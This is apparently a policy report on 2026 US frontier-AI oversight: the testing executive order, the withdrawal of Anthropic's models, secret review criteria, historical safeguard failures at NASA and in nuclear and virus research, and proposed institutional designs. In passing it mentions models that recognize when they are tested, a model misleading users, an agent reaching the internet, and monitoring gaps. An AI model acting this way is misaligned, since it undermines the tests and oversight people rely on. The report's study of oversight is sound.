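The US government then changed direction within weeks. After Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, officials began drafting an order that would give the government early access to powerful models. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump canceled the signing because he thought the order might be too burdensome, then signed it on June 2 after one change.

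Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order states that none of this is mandatory or a form of licensing. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. He also said the order should apply only to models with a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

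On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. It used an export-control order, which normally keeps sensitive technology from foreign countries. The models stayed offline until July 1. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on June 29 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. OpenAI first released it only to a limited group, for two weeks.

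Companies that had supported Trump's hands-off approach were unprepared for this. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation. Under Biden's order, companies had to submit reports, but the government had not taken a model off the market.

The administration finished its testing framework in early August and discussed it with AI executives. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources, the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability but exempts American open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing remains voluntary, but executives said skipping it would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety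 problem.

The exemption is odd as a safety measure. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall open weights once thousands of people have copied them, and users can remove an open model's filters. The exemption does less harm as long as open American models are weaker than the best closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if one caught up.

### Why secret criteria can tighten or loosen so easily

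The White House decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that government review before release is reasonable in principle, but distinguishes a governance process from officials' discretion. A process has published thresholds, time limits, results that outsiders can understand, and someone accountable, while discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

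Keeping a rule secret removes most of the obstacles to changing it. Suppose a published rule requires review of any model that can break into a certain class of system. To let a favored company skip review, an official has to rewrite the rule, grant a visible exception, or argue that the model lacks this ability, and critics can compare that argument with the model's known abilities. If the rule is unpublished, the official can just decide that no review is needed. The official can also demand a review that the rule never required, and the company may be unable to show that the demand is unusual.

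When the models came back after the 19-day withdrawal, the public had no published standard to compare them with. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made them safer, whether the government had found that its first judgment was wrong, or whether the two sides had reached a deal. Even if the government was right to act, the episode does not show what the next lab must do.

Secrecy also changes how labs behave. A lab that doesn't know the threshold can't plan its safeguards around it, and may instead put the effort into staying on good terms with officials. Anthropic's experience in February showed what can happen to a company that falls out with officials.

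Officials have reasons for discretion. They acted within days in June, while a legislature might have needed years, and publishing detailed hacking tests could teach attackers what to look for. But De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption have long combined published limits, such as the length of a key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could similarly publish which abilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

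### What moves officials

Rivalry with China is the reason American officials give most readily for moving faster. Hegseth's memo uses the language of an arms race throughout, and Kraus says competition with China partly drives the administration's wider resistance to regulation. But the rivalry was just as strong in June, when the same administration took two leading American models offline. Models that can break into computers are also useful to an enemy who steals or misuses them, so rivalry can justify either moving faster or imposing restrictions. Officials in the RAND exercises faced the same conflict.

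Industry lobbying has a clearer direction, and it probably helped to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. In an earlier European example, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French startup Mistral raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and early ally of President Macron, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral." Kraus uses this case to show that the retreat from regulation began before Trump's return. The timing fits lobbying well but does not prove that lobbying changed France's position, since France might have wanted a national AI champion anyway.

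A visible danger moved officials toward control. Sacks, an opponent of regulation, named Mythos as the kind of model that deserved review. All three American actions in June came before the Hugging Face breach in July, so a demonstration of dangerous ability was enough to prompt them without a major accident. But the danger officials had seen was hacking, and the resulting framework focuses on hacking, so a model that could help with biological weapons or sabotage its developer's research might not trigger a review.

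Elections can change policy faster than any of these. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump removed it within hours of taking office. How much an election can undo depends partly on the legal form of the safeguard:

| Safeguard | What happened | What the change took |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting requirements | Repealed in January 2025 | A president's signature |
| The Pentagon's own testing rules | Open to waiver from January 2026 | A department memo |
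| EU requirements for high-risk AI | Postponed | Amendment of a law by the European Parliament and member states |
| Early government access to US models | Introduced in June 2026 | A president's signature |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Imposed, then lifted after 19 days | Decisions by officials |

The EU's rules were the only ones in the table that officials could not change alone. They were still delayed, but because they were set in statute, the Commission had to explain why and persuade other institutions to agree. Congress has considered bills on testing frontier models but has passed none, so the next president could drop the June order as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

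A statute's wording matters as much as its existence. Hegseth used two laws to punish the same company for the same refusal. He was blocked under the law that required an "adversary" but has so far been able to proceed under the one that covered "any person."

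## What happened to safeguards on other hazardous technologies

The oldest AI safety frameworks date from 2023, so nobody knows how well they will last. Safeguards in spaceflight, nuclear weapons, virus research and nuclear power have much longer records, some compiled by investigators with access to internal documents. These records overrepresent failures, because governments investigate a crash far more thoroughly than a launch that somebody rightly postponed.

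### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings, called O-rings, that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

NASA, the US space agency, already had a safeguard for this problem. In July 1985, after a main O-ring seal failed on an earlier flight, it imposed a launch constraint that barred later shuttle flights unless someone formally waived it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the same manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed the constraint and waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy's project also did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, which kept it out of the system that tracked anomalies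 between flights.

A second safeguard required Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, to certify that they were ready. On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast in the 20s Fahrenheit, its engineers argued by telephone that cold would stiffen the rings and make them slower to seal. The worst earlier leakage had occurred on the coldest launch, when the rings were at 53°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

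NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The engineers' case had gaps. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who opposed the launch most strongly, admitted he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

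Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff felt they had to prove they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer."

Hardy's remark suggests that Thiokol had a veto. NASA could press the company to withdraw its objection, so it did not need to override the veto. NASA's highest officials never heard about the dispute, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

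### How deviations became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a case of managers breaking rules. After reading the original documents, she concluded that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine).

Vaughan calls her explanation the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw damage that the design did not allow for, studied it, applied a fix and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, they came to expect that damage and judged the next case against the new standard. *System Effects* describes why the warnings were easy to dismiss. Sometimes the flight after a damaged one had no damage, which suggested that the fix had worked. Sometimes the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage was so frequent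 that it looked normal.

A string of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the chance of disaster had been 4% on every flight, the program would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

Vaughan adds two conditions that kept the process going. NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress, so it stopped flights for clear threats but not to study ambiguous ones thoroughly. Launch reviewers also depended on the project teams for information, so they could only ratify what the teams already believed. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was without anyone keeping secrets.

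The commission emphasized flawed decisions by managers, which implies that replacing those managers should help. Vaughan's account implies a different remedy. NASA transferred or retired the managers, rewrote its launch rules and brought astronauts into management. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing, and over many flights NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

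That repetition supports Vaughan's theory. However, the Columbia investigation does not independently confirm it, because she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes. Her theory also explains the years of waivers better than it explains the final evening, when engineers objected explicitly and managers reversed the recommendation within an hour.

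### The independent technical authority

After the Challenger accident, the commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office in July 1986 but withheld the authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. Government auditors had criticized this in 1990, and NASA had not fixed it when Columbia was lost. The report also describes a 1996 contract that moved much of the safety work to a private company and removed tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections.

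The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board predicted that its recommended changes "will be internally resisted."

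NASA had begun designing a new safety center before the board published its report, but this was not the body the board wanted. NASA then created the technical authority separately. A group reviewing NASA's preparations for new flights judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But after shuttle flights resumed in 2005, a new administrator moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering organizations. About a decade later, NASA (2018) was reviewing whether the arrangement still did what the board had intended.

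The shuttle's 22 remaining missions were all completed safely, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. It had lost two crews in its first 113 missions, and at that rate it would fly 22 missions in a row without losing a crew about two-thirds of the time.

More recently, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed on two flights without a crew, and NASA accepted the risk and put two astronauts aboard in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and it could dock only because four of them recovered. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarizes the investigation NASA published in February 2026. Some staff felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared dissenting to "pushing a rock uphill." For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the program was within six months of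 a planned launch date, so its staff were usually working against a deadline.

This pressure came partly from NASA's reasonable goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts, so that a problem with one would not ground its astronauts. The investigators found that this goal led NASA to accept more risk, and NASA has acknowledged that it influenced engineering decisions.

NASA did hold back at the most important moment. It brought Starliner home empty and left the astronauts on the station until another company's capsule could collect them. In June 2026 it still had no date for Starliner's next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*. But NASA says its outside safety panel lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Even a well-designed check needs enough experts to carry it out, and SpaceQ's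 *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after American inspectors visited allied air bases in Europe around 1960 and, at one of them, found an allied pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with live American nuclear weapons. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe.

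Military commands resisted the locks because a code that arrived late, or never arrived, could make a weapon useless in a war, and because commanders trusted their own troops. They eventually accepted the locks partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse in a crisis, and dispersed weapons were harder for an enemy to destroy. Adoption was slow, and in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO allies, the defense secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks.

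The best-known dispute concerns the locks on Minuteman, Strategic Air Command's silo-based long-range missile. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that he had personally made sure the missiles had locks and considered them essential (Blair 2004). Blair says the locks were there, but the code was eight zeros until 1977 and every crew knew it. He attributes this to the command, which he says worried more that a lock would block an authorized launch than that someone would launch without permission.

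The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. In reply, Blair (2015) cited the 1973 technical manual, which specifies that the code switches are normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist of that time had no step for entering any other code, and a crew member only turned a switch. The Air Force's statement may be narrowly true, since nobody has fired a Minuteman in a war, but the documents strongly support Blair on how the system worked.

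Strategic Air Command introduced real codes 15 years after deploying the missile, and it did so to save money. It wanted fewer crew members, who would then be on duty more often and need to sleep during shifts. But a safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other near nuclear controls. (Crews had long broken the rule by napping, and the Air Force had ignored it.) The command relaxed the rule. According to its own history, it compensated by removing the code from the launch centers, so that nobody could launch without authorization while a colleague slept. Crews would now receive the code only with a launch order.

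Devices to prevent accidental nuclear explosions were also adopted slowly. In 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons broke up over North Carolina, and one of the bombs went through almost all the steps needed to detonate. By the early 1970s, engineers at the weapons laboratories had designed a system that isolated a weapon's critical circuits from stray electricity. They urged the military to add it to older weapons, but these upgrades competed with new weapons for money. Bombers on alert carried a missile without the system until 1990, when the defense secretary ordered the missile taken off them after the laboratories' concerns had reached Congress and the press.

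### The pause on virus research

The closest parallel to a pause in AI development is a US government pause on funding some virus experiments, because it restricted research itself. In these experiments, often called gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus to learn which changes would make it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could leak or that somebody could copy it. The White House paused the funding after a series of accidents at US government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax.

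In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It did not ban the research, so privately funded laboratories could continue.

An agency head could exempt work from the pause if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the agency exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. An exemption is not always a bypass. For example, MERS was killing people at the time, and ordinary mice do not catch it, so researchers who wanted to test drugs had to adapt either the mice or the virus. The weakness was that the agency that funded the work also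 decided whether it was urgent enough to continue.

Scientists and officials could also argue that a project fell outside the rule. In 2016 NIH told EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, that its planned experiments appeared to be covered by the pause. EcoHealth argued that the pause didn't apply because the bat viruses involved had not been shown to be dangerous to people. NIH agreed, on the condition that EcoHealth stop its experiments and report the result if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The funder and the researcher thus settled the scope of the rule between themselves. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A government inspector general also faulted NIH for not monitoring the grant effectively. The altered viruses were too different from the one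 that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects individually before funding them. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer for review, and the definition of research that needed review excluded vaccine development and disease surveillance. By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. That could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that the agency referred too few projects. The government's biosecurity advisers concluded that the definition was too narrow.

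In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also ended such funding in countries like China. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, a disease the 2014 pause had not covered. The 120 days passed without a new policy.

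American rules on this research have gone from a narrow pause to individual reviews and then to a broad suspension. Neither the pause nor the suspension required a vote in Congress, so officials could impose them quickly and could also decide when to end them.

### Nuclear power

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, some of its own experts doubted that the systems would work as expected. Critics argued that an agency promoting reactors could not judge such doubts fairly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to a separate agency.

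Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake in 1977, with less serious consequences. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned colleagues about it, but his warning never reached the other plants. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and still had some of the old promotional attitude, so separating the regulator from the promoter had not been enough to fix these problems, at least in the first few years.

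The industry responded by founding its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO's teams inspect and grade plants. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the companies' chief executives, who see how they compare with their peers. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, says the companies cooperated because they were "hostages of each other." Another meltdown at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

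INPO's influence had limits. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not fix the plant's problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and the president resigned. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

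American nuclear plants became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. No American power reactor has melted down since the accident.

It is hard to know how much credit INPO or the NRC deserves, because new training requirements, operating experience and better equipment all arrived in the same period. Safety and profit were also unusually well aligned, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. The evidence that the 1974 separation improved safety is weaker than the evidence for the changes after 1979, because the big improvements began only after the accident.

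Even a separate regulator can yield to pressure. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely out of concern for the owner's costs, and that it seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. In 2025 President Trump fired one of the NRC's commissioners and ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, so its independence from the White House is less secure than the 1974 law suggests.

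### What these records have in common

Under pressure, the burden of proof tended to shift to the people who wanted to stop. That happened at Thiokol in 1986 and at the NRC in 2001, and some Starliner staff felt it too. The shift is easy to miss because nobody has to change a rule. OpenAI resisted this shift when it tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, but less clearly when it released the model in September.

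The people who could grant exceptions also often wanted the activity to continue. Mulloy ran the booster project whose constraint he waived, and NIH exempted projects it had chosen to fund. Each may have judged honestly, but neither had to persuade anyone who was willing to see the work stop. Labs that decide whether their own competitor clauses apply are in the same position.

Senior officials sometimes believed a safeguard was working when it was not. McNamara thought real codes protected the missiles, and the launch director thought the booster contractor had no serious objection. A chief executive or minister who sincerely describes a lab's safeguards could be just as mistaken, so someone has to check the safeguards themselves.

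Reforms usually followed a public accident, and some weakened as memories faded and budgets fell. Those that lasted tended to benefit the people who had to follow them. Locks let commanders disperse their nuclear weapons, real launch codes let Strategic Air Command cut its crews, and careful maintenance kept reactors earning money. AI labs may similarly keep the controls that stop agents from wrecking the labs' systems, since those controls also protect the labs' research.

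### How far the comparison with AI holds

NASA and the Air Force were single organizations that answered to one government, which could at least order them to change. Nuclear power had dozens of companies, but most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing safety information. Frontier labs compete, and sharing a method that makes a model safer may reveal how the lab built it. People who propose an INPO for AI have to explain why rivals would be as open with each other as the utilities were.

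AI labs do have some of the same shared interest. The Hugging Face breach led to political pressure on the whole industry as well as on OpenAI. But a lab has less reason to help prevent an accident if it expects the accident to ruin a rival and bring in that rival's customers. And the harm from an AI accident may fall mostly on outsiders, whereas a nuclear meltdown also destroys the operator's own expensive plant.

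AI also changes much faster. NASA flew the same basic shuttle for 30 years, and its engineers misread the O-rings despite having years to study them. Labs replace their models every few months, so an accepted flaw has less time to become normal, but experience with one model is also less useful for judging the next. Institutions change slowly by comparison. Strategic Air Command took 15 years to adopt real launch codes, and INPO's members took most of two decades to reach their later level of reliability.

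The shuttle did not fly for 32 months after Challenger or for 29 months after Columbia, partly because NASA had to redesign and test hardware. OpenAI fixed its research environments and resumed training after 11 days. If safety fixes for AI usually take weeks, stopping to make them should be easier to accept. But a hurried fix may miss the underlying cause, as NASA's did even with more time.

The most important difference is probably that people disagree about what an AI accident looks like. Nobody could dispute that Challenger was lost. The Starliner flight was less clear-cut because its crew survived, and NASA took 20 months to classify it as its most serious type of mishap. The Space Review reports that NASA's safety panel thought this delay had confused decisions about how to bring the astronauts home.

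Most AI failures so far resemble Starliner more than Challenger, because it is unclear how serious they are. An agent that briefly reaches the internet, or a model that misleads its users, may be a minor fault or an early warning of something much worse. Virus research has the same problem, which is why scientists and officials spent years arguing over which experiments counted as dangerous. Models, unlike O-rings, can increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a long run of good test results may be even less reassuring for AI than 24 safe launches were for the shuttle.

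## Which institutional designs make safeguards harder to bypass

In spaceflight, virus research and nuclear power, safeguards tended to fail when the person who could grant an exception also wanted the work to continue. Designs for AI differ in who can waive a rule, who can detect a waiver, who can punish it, whether the rule also binds rivals, and whether the developer takes on its burden before there is pressure to waive it. Few of these designs have been tested in a real conflict, and many are only drafts.

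### Who can waive the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a risk decision only after making it. They need both bodies' approval beforehand only when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a release is delayed. In 2023, the company said the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board. It also said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

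Executives can still avoid the vote by deciding that a model's benefits justify its risks without mentioning rivals, or that the comparison with rivals played only a minor role. The board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could abolish the trust's vote. Both bodies also rely on a report that Anthropic's staff wrote. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a bad decision, one in four bad decisions would get past both. But if the report left out the crucial fact, both would probably miss the problem. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by also sending them the internal criticism. No publicly known case has tested the rule so far.

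OpenAI's board faced a test on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Formally, nobody could overrule it. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

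The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but little other leverage. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and had a license to its technology. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the board gave them almost no explanation for putting that sale at risk. Lawyers hired by the new board later concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows how little a board can do when its staff and main investor oppose it, but not whether a board could enforce a particular safeguard.

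A narrower power than firing the chief executive might have been easier for OpenAI's board to use. Staff who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might accept a month's delay to one product, especially if the directors published their reasons. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a condition that lets a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee is not publicly known to have used this power, and it can only do so effectively if the directors hear about problems in time. In 2022, OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee.

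Governments can waive their own rules too, as the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board does with its testing requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create a federal AI regulator, would limit this in some ways. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) requires the regulator to make its rules through the public procedure that federal agencies normally follow. The regulator could exempt more companies and models by raising the size at which the law covers them, but the change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

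The regulator would be weak, though. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to the role. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the bill for establishing the office in a single line of its definitions. An official in that position would find it hard to resist a secretary who wanted a favored company left alone.

The bill is more lenient with the labs' own rules. It makes the regulator wait 180 days to relax a size cutoff, but a lab could materially change its safety framework at once and would have 30 days afterward to publish a justification. California's SB 53 has the same 30-day deadline. A lab could therefore loosen a threshold and release a model before explaining the change.

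A better rule would delay any loosening by, say, 90 days and let a lab tighten its safeguards immediately. This would partly answer the objection that rigid rules go out of date, because a lab could still correct a mistaken threshold if it started before the threshold began to constrain its work. An emergency might need an exception, which somebody outside the lab could decide on. The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes out of date in a different way, since the regulator can raise the computing cutoff but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

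### Who can see that somebody waived it

California, New York and the EU make large developers disclose information they could once keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

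Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories agree to keep a safety framework, share it with the European Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have to show in some other way that they comply with the act.

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to breach its published framework, because the law requires the developer to write, implement and "comply with" it. But the developer chooses which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has written a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's public summary for the EU code. OpenAI's better-known Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex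 would therefore probably have to show that OpenAI breached the *Frontier Governance Framework* or misled the public, which SB 53 also prohibits.

Anthropic does the same, and thezvi concludes that a lab can write one submission for the law and another "for real." Separate documents have an advantage, because a lab that could be fined for breaking its most ambitious promises might make fewer of them. However, the enforceable document can be the weaker one. OpenAI's covers external releases but only some of the risks of internal use, where many of the risks from AI research arise.

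Employees may notice a bypass that never appears in a document. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Anthropic's policy goes further on paper. It gives staff a choice of at least two recipients for a report, one of whom must be a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. None of these protections compensates an employee whose shares lose value because of the disclosure, and that risk was one of the strongest deterrents at OpenAI.

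Outside reviewers have produced the best evidence so far. METR found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, and METR and Redwood Research found monitoring gaps at OpenAI. An ordinary reader of published documents could not have discovered either problem. In both cases, though, the company had invited the reviewers.

According to thezvi, neither lab has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised to evaluators. Anthropic's written policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the board and the trust don't yet have to wait for their comments before deciding.

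Reviewers are also easier to influence if the lab pays them. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, which it did until Enron collapsed in 2001. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pay its auditor but would bar either from having a financial interest in the other. The government would also license verification organizations to assess the largest developers. An organization would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organization a reason to be strict. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organizations were still independent of the industry.

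Government inspectors inside a lab would not depend on the lab for income. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and they have probably prevented many problems. But the Davis-Besse plant kept running with a hole in its reactor lid even though it had resident inspectors. Inspectors also need superiors who are willing to act on the problems they find.

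### Who can punish it

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones. Both states' penalties are too small to deter a lab that expects to gain a lot from an early release.

A daily fine grows for as long as a lab keeps breaking the rule. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its top tier begins at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would take about a fifth of revenue from a company at that cutoff while the violation lasted, but only about 0.6% from a company with $60 billion in annual revenue.

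The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company with $60 billion in revenue could owe $1.8 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Its powers to enforce these duties were due to begin in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, so a breach during that year carried no EU fine.

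California has not visibly enforced SB 53. The best-known allegation under the law, a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, has led to no publicly known penalty. Confidential investigations are normal, but a penalty deters other labs only if they believe it will come, and without visible enforcement they have little reason to expect one.

Lawsuits by people harmed by AI could add to the pressure. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough. Liability is especially inadequate for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Courts also act after the harm, and victims have to prove what caused it.

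Some proposals would put individuals at legal risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require executives to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company complied with the rules. Shareholders bear most of a fine, but an executive who signed a false certificate could go to prison. Executives would probably respond by insisting on vague rules that they could safely certify.

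Officials can also use a penalty against a company they dislike, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the government a say in which partners get early access could "open the door to potential weaponization," according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce this danger. Having more than one enforcer reduces the opposite danger, that officials will go easy on companies they favor. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce its penalties, so they could act even if federal officials ignored a violation.

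### Who could stop a model under the pending US bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws that would let the government stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table adds the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October.

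| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | The developer's actions create an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce secretary | The model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous, before internal or outside use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After certain reported incidents |
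| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

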